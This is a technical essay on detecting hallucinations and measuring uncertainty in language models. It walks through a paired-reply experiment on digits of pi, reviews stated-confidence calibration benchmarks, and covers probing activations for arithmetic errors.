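The experiment sets difficulty by frequency. For each example, the program draws a rate q evenly from the range 0.001 to 0.1 and then draws the position N from a geometric distribution with that rate. This is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability q and letting N be the number of the toss that gives the first head. The program discards any N of 10,000 or more, which almost never occurs. Averaging over q gives

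P(N = n) = (1/0.099) × ∫ q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ dq, with q running from 0.001 to 0.1,

which works out as

P(N = n) = [0.999ⁿ(1 + 0.001n) − 0.9ⁿ(1 + 0.1n)] / [0.099 × n(n + 1)].

For n = 1, this is 0.0505, the average of q. Multiplying by 51.2 million gives the expected number of training examples for each digit.

| Position of the digit | Expected training examples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600,000 |
| 10 | 1,400,000 |
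| 100 | 51,000 |
| 236 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 380 |
| 2,000 | 52 |
| 2,506 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 11 |

Varying q makes the decline gradual. With a fixed rate of 0.1, digit 100 would appear only about 150 times and digit 200 almost never. With the mixture, each doubling of the position between 100 and a few hundred cuts the frequency to roughly a quarter, so each digit is only a little rarer than the one before. At some point the digits become too rare for the model to learn. Johnson and colleagues print sample replies for two positions, and describe the model as having learned digit 236, which is an 8, but not digit 2,506.

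The test covers positions 1 to 3,000. Even digit 3,000 should appear in about 11 examples, which contain about 23 replies, and about 16 of those state or spell out the digit. The model therefore almost certainly saw every question in the test during training. The test measures whether a detector can recognise facts that the model saw too rarely to learn, but it doesn't cover questions whose answers were never in the training text. The expected count is below one by digit 5,000, so a test on later positions would cover those questions too.

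The test also weights the digits very differently from the training data. It takes the same number of replies for every position, so digits 1,001 to 3,000 make up two thirds of the test but only about 0.35% of the training examples. The first 100 digits make up 3% of the test and 91% of the training examples. The model's overall error rate on the test therefore depends heavily on the choice to stop at digit 3,000. If the test had stopped at digit 300, a much smaller share of the replies would have been false.

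### How the program labels a reply

After training, Johnson and colleagues sample 120 replies for each of the 3,000 positions, or 360,000 in all. They sample tokens according to the model's probabilities but block any token with a probability below 0.005. This should remove many of the rare errors on digits the model has learned, so that most of the false replies come from digits it has not learned.

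To label a reply, the program looks up the digit and checks whether the grammar could have produced that exact sentence for that digit. If not, the reply counts as a statistical hallucination, which the paper defines as a response that the true answer distribution would never produce. For digit 24, which is 3, the program accepts "That's an odd number" and "It's spelled with 5 letters" and rejects "That's 6". This check needs no markers around the answer, no rules for different number formats and no judge.

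In this task, statistical hallucinations are nearly the same as false statements. The reply "Reply hazy, try again" always counts as right, although it contains no claim about pi. It makes up 1% of the training replies for every digit, so a model that imitates the data well will produce it equally often whether or not it has learned the digit, and won't use it as a way of abstaining.

The program also counts a true statement as a hallucination if its form is outside the grammar. The paper's main text gives "Sure, it's spelled with three letters" as an example of a target reply, but the grammar in the appendix writes letter counts as numerals. The program would therefore reject this sentence even when it is true, as it is for the digit 6. This is unlikely to affect many labels, because a model trained only on numerals has little reason to write the number as a word. Garbled replies are a more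 realistic case, since they do sometimes occur. The program counts them as hallucinations whether or not they state anything false.

### What guessing scores

A model that has learned the grammar but not the digit can still say something true. If it treats all ten digits as equally likely, it gets the value or the spelling right 10% of the time and the parity right half the time. The letter count takes a little more work. Three digit names have three letters (one, two, six), four have four (zero, four, five, nine) and three have five (three, seven, eight). A guess in those proportions is right with probability 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34. Weighting each kind of statement by its share of the grammar gives

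0.99 × (0.56 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.50 + 0.13 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.34) + 0.01 ≈ 0.21.

About 21% of the replies about a completely unknown digit are therefore true by luck. Nearly two thirds of these lucky replies concern parity or the number of letters. (The misprint matters here. Anyone who took 0.9 as a relative weight and rescaled the four weights to sum to 1 would get 27%.)

A true reply is weak evidence that the model knows the digit. Suppose a model knew half the digits perfectly and guessed at the rest. About 17.5% of its true replies would be lucky guesses, and the labels would not distinguish them from the others. A detector that correctly detected that the model was guessing would give those replies low confidence scores, which would lower the detector's measured performance. The labels correctly record whether each statement is true, but not whether the model had grounds for it.

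A single reply doesn't clearly show whether the model has learned a digit, but taking many replies for each digit partly solves this problem. Out of 120 replies, a model that is guessing should produce about 26 true ones, give or take 4 or 5, while a model that has learned the digit should produce close to 120. The share of true replies therefore shows fairly clearly which digits the model has learned.

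A detector can also score above chance by exploiting guessing rates. Suppose it ignores both the model and the position, and ranks replies about unknown digits only by the kind of statement: the fixed phrase highest, then parity, then letter counts, with values and spellings last. Its AUROC on these replies would be about 0.75, because vague statements are more often true. This ranking would help someone decide which replies to trust, but it doesn't measure what the model has learned. Scoring each kind of statement separately would remove the advantage. Limiting the grammar to values and spellings would also remove it, and would cut the rate of correct guesses to 10%, but the replies would then vary less in meaning, and the task is partly meant to test that variation.

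### Which digit is digit 24?

The appendix counts from the first digit after the decimal point, so digit 1 is 1, digit 2 is 4 and digit 24 is 3. All four training examples printed there follow this rule. The paper's main text, however, introduces the task with digit 24 and lists replies that would be true if that digit were 6, such as "It is spelled S I X". Counting the leading 3 as the first digit would make digit 24 a 4. Counting both the leading 3 and the decimal point would make it a 6, but the researchers may have made up the example without looking up the digit.

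The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the results. The model learns the counting convention from its training replies, so any consistent convention works if the program uses the same list of digits to write those replies and to label the model's output.

Whether the leading 3 counts as a digit would matter when putting the same question to a general-purpose model, whose training text includes both conventions. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) reproduces a model's written reasoning about the first seven digits of pi. The model goes back and forth between 3.141592 and 1415926, then gives both. Asking for "the 24th digit after the decimal point" avoids the ambiguity.

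## Which detectors worked on digits of pi, and why

The detector that did best on the pi task computes each reply's probability twice, first directly after the question and then with the same reply already in the text. If the reply becomes much more probable the second time, the model was guessing. Johnson and colleagues compared this method with token probabilities and with agreement among samples. When each method accepted the same number of replies, a similar or smaller share of those accepted by this one were false. The test dates from 2024 and covers one small model, so it is weak evidence about today's systems. But the mathematics behind the method does not depend on the model's size, and later papers have extended it.

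### Training on pairs of replies

A single answer per question is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 50% for every coin in a bag. The coins may all be fair, in which case nobody could predict better. Or half may have two heads and half two tails, in which case the model lacks a fact about each coin. If someone tosses each coin once, half the tosses come up heads either way. With two tosses per coin, fair coins give all four combinations equally often, while each trick coin lands the same way both times.

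Pair prediction applies this idea to text, which is why each training example for pi has a request x and two independent true replies, y₁ and y₂. The model learns to predict the first reply from the request, and the second from the request and the first reply together. The loss for one example is

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | y₁, x).

A model that has learned the digit does not need the first reply to predict the second, but a model that has not learned it does better by using the first reply, because after "That's six" the second reply must also be true of a 6. Training therefore pushes the model to copy facts from the first reply only when it lacks them. Johnson and colleagues call this cheating and compare it to a student who looks at a neighbour's paper when stuck.

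Sampled pairs show that the model learned to do this. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, the second reply almost always agreed with the first, whatever the first reply was. For digit 236, which it had correctly learned is 8, one first reply was wrong and the second contradicted it.

To score a reply y, the program computes its probability as a first reply, then places y in the text as the first reply and computes its probability as the second. The confidence score is the ratio

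C = p(y) / p(y | y).

The table converts some of the printed log-probabilities to percentages.

| Digit | Reply | Probability alone | Probability after itself | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236 (learned) | That's eight | 5.7% | 5.5% | 1.05 |
| 236 (learned) | Sure, that is spelled with 5 letters | 0.79% | 0.84% | 0.93 |
| 2,506 (not learned) | That's an even number | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0.53 |
| 2,506 (not learned) | That is spelled with 5 letters | 0.51% | 1.8% | 0.28 |
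| 2,506 (not learned) | That's spelled S E V E N | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.09 |

Most of the increase is in the tokens that state a fact about the digit. The probability of opening words such as "Sure, that's" hardly changes, because seeing one opening does not help predict another. Dividing by p(y | y) therefore cancels the variation in wording and leaves the uncertainty about the digit.

The grammar can be used to check these scores. A model that assigned 100% probability to the digit being 7 would give "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 2.8%. The trained model gave it 0.22%, which implies about an 8% probability that the digit was 7, compared with a C of 0.09. The same calculation for "That's an even number" gives 62%, compared with a C of 0.53.

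### Why C limits the rate of false replies

The only assumption in the proof is that the model is calibrated on pairs. A model treats some questions alike, such as those about digits it has not learned. For one such group of questions and a fixed reply y, let p be the probability of y under the true answer distribution. p varies across the group and is zero wherever y is false. E denotes the average over the group.

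A calibrated model gives y the probability E[p]. The two replies are independent once the question is fixed, so the true probability of getting y twice is p², and a calibrated model gives the pair (y, y) the probability E[p²]. The probability of y after y is then E[p²]/E[p], and

C = E[p] ÷ (E[p²]/E[p]) = E[p]² / E[p²].

Since the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, C is at most 1. It equals 1 only when p is the same for every question in the group, which means the model's probability for y is exactly right.

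Now let t be 1 for questions where y is possible and 0 for the others. Multiplying p by t changes nothing, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[p]² = E[p × t]² ≤ E[p²] × E[t²] = E[p²] × P(p > 0).

Dividing by E[p²] shows that P(p > 0) is at least C. The probability that y is a statistical hallucination is therefore at most 1 − C. (Johnson and colleagues reach the same bound through Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's.)

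A C of 0.1 means that, across the questions the model cannot tell apart, a reply like this one may be false up to 90% of the time. That rate applies only to the group, because digit 2,506 has one value and any given reply about it is either true or false.

The bound gives a threshold for selective answering. If the model is calibrated, a system that replies only when 1 − C is at most 0.05 will give false replies at most 5% of the time. This holds however the system generates its replies, as long as it uses the question only through the model's outputs. It can sample once and abstain if the reply fails, keep sampling until a reply passes, or search for the most probable reply that passes.

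The bound is exact when p is always either zero or a single nonzero value. This is nearly true for pi, because the grammar gives "That's 7" the same probability for every digit that is a 7. If the model guesses evenly among ten digits, p equals some constant c for a tenth of the questions and zero for the rest. Then E[p] is 0.1c, E[p²] is 0.1c², and C is 0.1, which is consistent with 90% of such replies being false.

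In ordinary text, the bound would often be too pessimistic. Suppose a reply is true for every question in a group, but people give it 1% of the time for half of the questions and 3% of the time for the rest. Then E[p] is 0.02 and E[p²] is 0.0005, so C is 0.8. The bound allows a 20% rate of false replies when the real rate is zero, because the model has not learned how people's phrasing varies between the questions. Phrasing does not vary between questions in the pi task, so it is an unusually favourable test for C.

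### Where ordinary probability fails

A rare phrasing of a known fact can be less probable than a common phrasing of a guess. For a digit that is 7, the grammar produces "Sure, it is 7" with probability

0.99 × 0.02 × 0.56 × 0.616 × 0.677 ≈ 0.0046.

"That's 7" makes the same statement with an opening about eleven times as common, so its probability is 0.050 when the model knows the digit. A model that is guessing among ten digits gives it a tenth of that, 0.0050, which is still higher than the probability of the known reply with the rarer opening. C ranks the known reply higher, scoring it 1 and the guess 0.1.

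(The printed scores suggest that the trained model's grammar had two weights the other way round from the paper's appendix, which gives numerals 0.677 and words 0.323. The model gave "That's eight" 5.7% and "That is 8" only 1.9%. If so, the figures above belong to "Sure, it is seven" and "That's seven".)

We can calculate from the grammar how much such reversals matter. For an idealised model that has learned half the digits and guesses evenly at the rest, the most probable guesses are "That's an even number" and "That's an odd number", at about 2.1% each. Roughly 55% of its replies about known digits are more probable than that, so they rank above every guess. The others overlap in probability with guesses, mostly guesses about parity. The AUROC is about 0.92 for total probability and 0.96 for C.

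C's AUROC stays below 1 because the labels count lucky guesses as right. But the guessing rates described earlier raise it, since a guess about parity gets 0.5 and a guess about the value gets 0.1.

The idealised gap between the two scores is small because the replies are short. An unknown digit lowers the probability of a reply by a factor of ten, while the choice of wording can lower it by a factor of about 35. In longer replies, there would be more choices of wording and the factor of ten would matter less, so total probability should do worse.

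### The comparison on 3,000 digits

Johnson and colleagues gave each of the 360,000 sampled replies five scores:

- the total log-probability of the reply;
- the log-probability divided by the number of tokens;
- the number of replies with the same meaning in a group of 10 samples for that digit;
- the same count among all 120 samples for that digit;
- −|1 − C|, which is highest when C is closest to 1.

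For each score, they sorted the replies from most to least confident, went down the list, and plotted the share of accepted replies that were false against the share of all replies accepted so far. A lower curve is better, and the curve for C was level with or below those of the other methods. The paper gives no AUROC or other summary figure, and the curves come from a single trained model, so it is hard to say how large or stable the advantage was.

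Dividing a reply's log-probability by its length is meant to correct for long replies having low probabilities, but here it favors replies that contain predictable tokens. Once a model has written "S E V", the remaining letters of "seven" are nearly certain, which raises the average. The guess "That's spelled S E V E N" has a log-probability of −6.1 over seven words and letters, or −0.87 each. The true reply, "That's eight", has −2.9 over two words, or −1.43 each. The guess therefore ranks higher, although it is far less probable in total.

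Like semantic entropy, the two clustering scores compare meanings, but they score each reply separately. A lookup table decides which replies match, so there is no second language model to introduce errors. "Sure, it's the number 3" and "That is three" count as the same, but a reply that spells the word "three" counts as different, even though it implies the same digit.

That rule explains much of why clustering is weak with 10 samples. Even when a model consistently gets the digit right, say 3, its replies are divided among value, parity, spelling and letter count. About 13% of them spell out the digit's name, so a true spelling has a 29% chance of matching none of the nine other samples. A model that picks digits uniformly at random gives any particular value in about 5.5% of its replies, so a false value has a 40% chance of matching at least one other sample. Small clusters therefore contain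 many true replies as well as false ones.

With 120 samples, the counts separate true replies from guesses better. A true spelling should belong to a cluster of about 16 and a guessed value to one of about 8. Guesses about parity still form clusters of about 12, which can overlap with those of true spellings and letter counts. A looser matching rule that grouped all replies consistent with the same digit might do better, but someone would have to write it for each task. C needs no matching rule and only one generated reply and two scoring passes, but it requires a specially trained model.

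Unlike a log-probability, a value of C corresponds to a particular error rate. The ranking curves do not show this second advantage. When Johnson and colleagues sorted the replies into bins by C, the share of false replies in each bin was generally slightly below 1 − C, as the proof predicts. They also averaged C over blocks of 40 neighbouring digits, which the model had seen about equally often. After they removed extreme values, the averages closely followed the share of true replies.

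### Confidences above 1

The extreme values were surprising because a calibrated model cannot produce a C above 1. E[p²] would have to be smaller than E[p]², which would make the variance negative. Most values above 1 were only slightly above it, and those replies were usually true. A few values were around 10,000 or larger, and most of those replies were false.

One example is the garbled reply "That's spelled E two" for digit 2,506. The model gave it a probability of about 0.001% as a first reply and thousands of times less as a second, so C was 4,900. For digit 236, the reply "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters" had a C of 15,000. The sentence is grammatical, but no digit's name has eight letters, and the model probably confused the digit 8 with the number of letters in its name. It gave "8" a probability of about 1.6% at that point, so the rule that blocks tokens below 0.5% would not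 have prevented the mistake.

In both cases, the model made an unlikely slip in the first reply and did not repeat it in the second, so it was more accurate the second time. This would not happen with a calibrated model, because both replies would come from the same distribution. A calibrated model would also give the pair (y₁, y₂) the same probability in either order. A transformer that predicts one token at a time must learn this symmetry from examples. The training text contains no garbled replies, so the model never learns what should follow one. It can therefore be badly calibrated on the many strings that do not occur in training, even if it is well calibrated on the replies that do.

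Ranking by C would put the worst replies at the top, and a strict threshold would keep only those. Johnson and colleagues therefore rank by |1 − C|, which puts a reply with a C of 4,900 at the bottom. They also tried treating every value above 1 as 1, and replacing C with 1/C when C exceeds 1. For a calibrated model, all of these methods give the same ranking.

Using |1 − C| is a sensible repair, but the proof does not cover it, and it rejects some true replies. "Sure, that's spelled E I G H T" has a C of about 1.16 for digit 236, so |1 − C| is about 0.16, and a threshold of 0.05 would exclude the reply even though the model knows the digit. The researchers adopted |1 − C| after seeing the outliers on this task, so the pi result is a somewhat generous test of it.

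They used the same rule on one other task, a grid game in which an 85-million-parameter model imitates experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts know which patch is unsafe, but the model sees it only half the time. When the model could not see the patch, the filter rejected paths across the lake and kept those around it. When the model could see the patch, the filter rejected a few safe paths.

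### What the method needs

The first requirement is two independent answers to each training question, not the same answer written twice. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025), which extends pair prediction to numerical outputs, proves that a model trained on duplicates recovers only its total uncertainty. With duplicates in the pi task, the second reply would always equal the first, so p(y | y) would be 1 and C would be p(y), the ordinary probability that C was meant to improve on.

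Some fields naturally produce independent pairs. Foglia and colleagues use wind-tunnel measurements, which engineers often repeat anyway. Web text is much less suitable because pages copy one another. If two pages match only because one copied the other, training on them makes the model predict matches even on facts it has learned, and C comes out too low.

Independent answers can also be false. If nearly everyone who answers a question believes the same myth, the training pairs will agree, the model will learn the myth, and C will be close to 1. The bound covers only replies that the source of the training answers would never give. On pi, that source is a program that makes no mistakes, so the bound covers every wrong answer there.

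The other main requirement is calibration, and the guarantee applies to questions drawn from the training distribution. The pi test instead weights all positions equally. This probably did little harm, because digits at neighbouring positions appear almost equally often in training and the model can tell early positions from late ones. But late digits are so rare that training does little to correct the model's probabilities for them, so it is encouraging that C worked on them at all.

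The evidence beyond synthetic text comes from images. Johnson and colleagues trained networks to predict pairs of labels that people had given to small photographs, with more than 50 labels per photograph available for checking. They measured the gap between each method's estimated squared error and its actual squared error. The gaps were 0.018 and 0.009 for the two pair-trained networks and 0.039 for an ensemble of eight separately trained networks, whose disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. On a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the pair-trained networks' gaps rose only to 0.022 and 0.011, while the ensemble's rose to 0.134 because it became much less accurate and its uncertainty estimate did not increase.

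### What later work has added

Two answers per question reveal the mean and variance of p within a group, which are all that C uses. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) generalises this to k answers, which reveal the first k moments. As k grows, the model's output can approach the full distribution of p. This would add little for pi, but for ordinary text it could help to distinguish a reply that is sometimes impossible from one that is always possible but varies in popularity, for which C is too pessimistic.

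They also show how to obtain these estimates from an already trained model without retraining it. The procedure takes a group of inputs that the model treats alike, collects k answers for each, and uses the observed frequencies of the answer sets. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of possible answers. With two answers per input, an error tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, their formula gives about 1,000 inputs per group for yes-or-no answers and about 13.5 million for the 441 sentences of the pi grammar. These numbers are sure to suffice, so fewer inputs might be enough, but free text has vastly more than 441 possible answers. Their experiments are on image classification.

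For yes-or-no questions, the data requirements are now well understood. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) start from any classifier that reports a probability and a variance. They code the two labels for each input as 0 or 1, then fit one curve to predict the first label from the classifier's outputs and another to predict the product of the two labels. Because the labels are independent, the product averages to E[p²], so the two curves give the correct mean and variance.

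With a little random noise added to the classifier's outputs, the error of the calibration measurement shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so four times as many pairs roughly halve the error. No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The curves can also be used to correct the classifier, a step named second-order Platt scaling after a standard method for ordinary calibration.

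Paired labels are hard to collect, so a criterion that needs only one label per input would be useful. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes one, called epistemic calibration, for models that report a whole distribution over probabilities. It requires that, among inputs with the same reported distribution, the share of positive labels equal that distribution's mean.

Hoarau's criterion is stricter than ordinary calibration. It can detect models whose mean prediction is wrong at some levels of reported uncertainty, but it cannot replace a second answer to the same question. Suppose every coin in a bag is fair, but a model gives each one an even chance of having two heads or two tails. The model's mean prediction is 50% heads, and half the tosses land heads, so it passes. Its uncertainty is still of the wrong kind, because it represents a missing fact about each coin when the outcome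 is due to chance. Only a second toss of the same coin would reveal this error.

No published work appears to test pair prediction on a large language model. Johnson and colleagues left that to future work, but suggested that collecting paired answers for fine-tuning may be easier, especially for large models, than using uncertainty methods that depend on a model's architecture. Pasting a reply into an ordinary model's prompt and measuring how much more probable the reply becomes would not give the same guarantee. Ordinary text repeats statements for many reasons, so a model trained on it may repeat a statement whether or not it has learned the fact.

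*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) is perhaps the closest related work on language. It treats epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that would disappear after seeing unlimited answers from the same source. For example, a teacher who had seen a student's answers to a very large set of questions could predict the student's next answer, apart from random slips. The method trains a language model to predict further answers from earlier ones. Because those answers are to different questions about one person, the method measures missing knowledge about the person, whereas C measures missing knowledge about the answer to one question.

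Most other work on large models compares answers from several models instead. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that when a model's own samples mostly agreed, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. Comparing models can therefore help detect the consistent errors that semantic entropy misses, as long as the other models don't make the same errors.

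This approach is weakest when models share errors, and the pi task is an extreme case. If five models have all failed to learn digit 2,506, each will give every possible value a probability near 10%. Their predictions will then agree almost perfectly, so a measure based on disagreement will indicate almost no missing knowledge. In each model, C would be about 0.1 for a guessed value.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this effect in several families of open models. They split the error that better prediction could remove into the part removed by pooling the models' predictions and the part that remains after pooling. By their fitted curves, doubling the models' size reduces the first part by 8% to 13% and the second by 15% to 20%. Disagreement between models therefore captures a growing share of the removable error as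 the models get larger, but it misses some of that error at every size they tested.

It is also still difficult to separate the two kinds of uncertainty using an ordinary model's answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) studied ambiguous questions, keeping the set of clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered. The estimate of a question's ambiguity should have stayed the same, but it changed with the model, so gaps in the models' knowledge were affecting it. The paper's own method significantly reduced the correlation between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty in 62% of settings. On pi, the second training reply made it possible to separate them, but the large models in these studies had no equivalent.

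## Arithmetic as a test of stated confidence and internal signals

The pi experiment needed a model trained from scratch, but arithmetic problems allow a similar test of existing models. A program can generate any number of new problems, make them harder by using longer numbers, and check every answer. Researchers have used such problems to test the confidence that models state in words, and to see whether a model's activations reveal errors that its stated confidence does not.

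### CalibratedMath

*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind, CalibratedMath, built for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Its 21 question types fall into three groups. Add-subtract also includes rounding and simple number sequences, and Multiply-divide also includes remainders, percentages and fractions. Multi-answer questions have several right answers, as in "Name any prime number smaller than 100". Most types come in several levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of digits and in format ("1000" or "1,000").

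The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the Add-subtract group to write a confidence after each answer. For each type and level of question, they sampled 100 questions and used the share that GPT-3 answered correctly as the target confidence for all 100 answers. In one example from the paper, GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the target is 19% because it answered only 19% of the questions of that kind correctly. The training therefore teaches the model how hard each kind of question is for it, but gives it no direct information about whether a particular answer is right.

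They then tested the model on the other two groups without further training. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 21% in Add-subtract and 65% in Multi-answer. To be well calibrated on Multi-answer, the model therefore had to state much higher confidence than in training, and on unfamiliar types of question.

The table compares the stated percentages with three alternatives: the probability the model assigns to its answer, the probability it assigns to the word "True" after fine-tuning on right and wrong answers, and a constant equal to the average accuracy in training. The calibration error is like ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers. All figures are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

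| Confidence score | Multi-answer, Brier score | Multi-answer, calibration error | Multiply-divide, Brier score | Multiply-divide, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| Probability of "True" | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

Stated percentages did best on Multi-answer, but knowing the model's average accuracy on that task in advance would close most of the gap between the constant and the stated percentages, without separating any right answer from a wrong one. A constant confidence c has a Brier score of a(1 − a) + (a − c)², where a is the model's accuracy. The constant's scores fit an average accuracy of about 26% in training, 57% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Giving every Multi-answer response a confidence of 57% would score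 24.5. Using the average accuracy in the same way on Multiply-divide would score 14.6, which is better than the stated percentages.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-3 had merely learned to state low confidence when the numbers were long. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the same training targets, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format as inputs. They compared it with a version of GPT-3 that stated its confidence in one of five words. On Multiply-divide, the regression had a Brier score of 17.7 and GPT-3 had 12.7 (lower is better), so number size and format did not fully explain GPT-3's result. On Multi-answer, their Brier scores were nearly tied, at 29.7 and 29.0, although GPT-3 had a lower calibration error (24.0 against 31.2).

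However, the regression was a weak baseline. The training questions contained no multiplication, so it could not learn how hard multiplication is for GPT-3, and it did worse than the constant on Multiply-divide. Putting 50 examples in GPT-3's prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning it on thousands, which is better evidence that the model already had some information about difficulty.

### Stated confidence in newer models

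Newer models can state their confidence as a percentage without special training, and on short calculations the best of them give well-calibrated ones. *ConfidenceBench* has 50 multiple-choice calculation questions, such as taking the third decimal digit of √867, multiplying it by √456 and rounding to the nearest integer. All but one of the 15 models tested answered these questions accurately and with well-calibrated confidence, the exception being Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Across all four of the benchmark's categories, which also cover spatial puzzles and word recall, five models had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%.

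High accuracy makes calibration easy, though, since a model that is right 98% of the time can state 98% for every answer. Harder questions are more informative. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then attempt 87 of them. Its probabilities were far too high, but more often than not it had given a higher probability to a problem it solved than to one it did not. This task differs from rating a finished sum because the problems have no computable answers and the model gave its probabilities before trying to solve them.

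Small open models do much worse. Instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 competition mathematics problems. On a scale of 1 to 5, the model's average stated confidence was 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples.

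Models may be overconfident partly because they favour answers presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they totalled 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answer and 198% to 315% when the conversation attributed it to the model.

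Another possible cause is the order in which a model processes a sum. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small models judge whether a worked sum such as "5 + 8 = 16" is valid. The models relied mainly on components in their middle layers that check whether the numbers match on the surface, but they computed the sum mostly in later layers. When the researchers fed activations from later layers back into earlier ones, the models detected errors much better. The models had apparently computed the correct result too late for the check to use it.

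Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations. The two signals may still be related, because activations along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together. But if activations carry information about accuracy that the stated percentage leaves out, a probe may be able to read it directly.

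### Reading errors from activations

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried this on simple additions. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, pairs of three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1,000. They included two worked examples in the prompt and told the model to write the whole equation, as in "652+185=837". They recorded the activations in each of the model's 26 layers at the equals sign, just before the model writes the first digit of its answer. They then trained separate probes for each layer.

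The probes deal only with the hundreds digit, which the model writes first. One probe predicts the digit the model is about to write, and another predicts the correct digit. If the two differ, the detector flags an error. Another version of the detector uses a small neural network trained directly on whether the model's digit is right. Ignoring the tens and ones digits leaves out almost no errors, because 3,328 of the 3,329 wrong sums the researchers counted had a wrong hundreds digit.

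They trained the probes on a set of 800 sums, about half of them wrong, with 30% held out for testing. In the last layers, the better probes recovered both the model's digit and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. Most of the error detectors were also more than 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

An error detector could succeed by doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the two input numbers, and these recovered each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. The error detectors were still close to chance in the early layers, so having the inputs available was not enough. The researchers conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct sum, which the model sometimes fails to use. Similarly, probes in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025)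 recovered the correct result from the activations in 56.8% of wrong subtractions, 26.3% of wrong multiplications and 94.4% of wrong divisions.

A probe may recognise difficult questions instead of wrong answers, and this is harder to rule out. Yuan and colleagues also trained a probe, and its AUROC on the 200 competition problems was 0.95. This figure is uncertain, because the AUROC was 0.80 in a smaller test of 89 problems with the same model. They then sampled several solutions to the same problem and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong ones. The average difference was 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, so much of the probe's success came from separating hard problems from easy ones.

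That would explain why the probe was little help in choosing among solutions. When Yuan and colleagues used it to pick the best of twelve solutions to each problem, 62% of its choices were right, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The addition test has only one answer per sum, so it does not allow the same comparison. A detector trained only on the two input numbers would be a useful baseline, because it could learn which sums are hard without access to the model's activations.

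### Moving the probe to word problems

Sun and colleagues next applied the same probes to sums inside word problems. They kept the addition-only problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, replaced the numbers with random ones from 100 to 999, and told the model to write each step as an equation. This gave 685 steps, about half of them correct. Probes trained only on isolated sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly the same as probes trained on the word problems themselves.

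The sampling may have affected this result. From each solution, the researchers took the first wrong equation, or the first equation if all were right. Right examples therefore always came from the start of a solution, while wrong ones could come from later. Detectors trained on these steps could learn to use position as a clue. Detectors trained on isolated sums could not learn this, but their scores might still change with the length of the text before the sum.

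The detectors' accuracy fell further when the model could write its reasoning freely. The best detector, trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers, was 72% accurate. The labels were also less reliable here because another language model had to extract the numbers from each step, although the researchers checked 20 extractions by hand and found them accurate. Both kinds of word problem still involve addition, so moving to them from plain sums is a much smaller change than moving to factual questions.

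The researchers also used the detector to decide which steps the model should redo. The detector flagged 200 of the 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. Asking the model to recalculate corrected at most 21 of the 178 (11.8%). With most wordings of the request, the model kept its answers on all 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged.

### When errors are rare

Gemma got between 98.3% and 98.6% of the three-digit additions right, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. In a larger count covering nearly every pair of numbers within the limits, it made 3,329 errors in 319,972 sums, or 1.04%. An error rate this low is a problem for anyone training or testing a detector.

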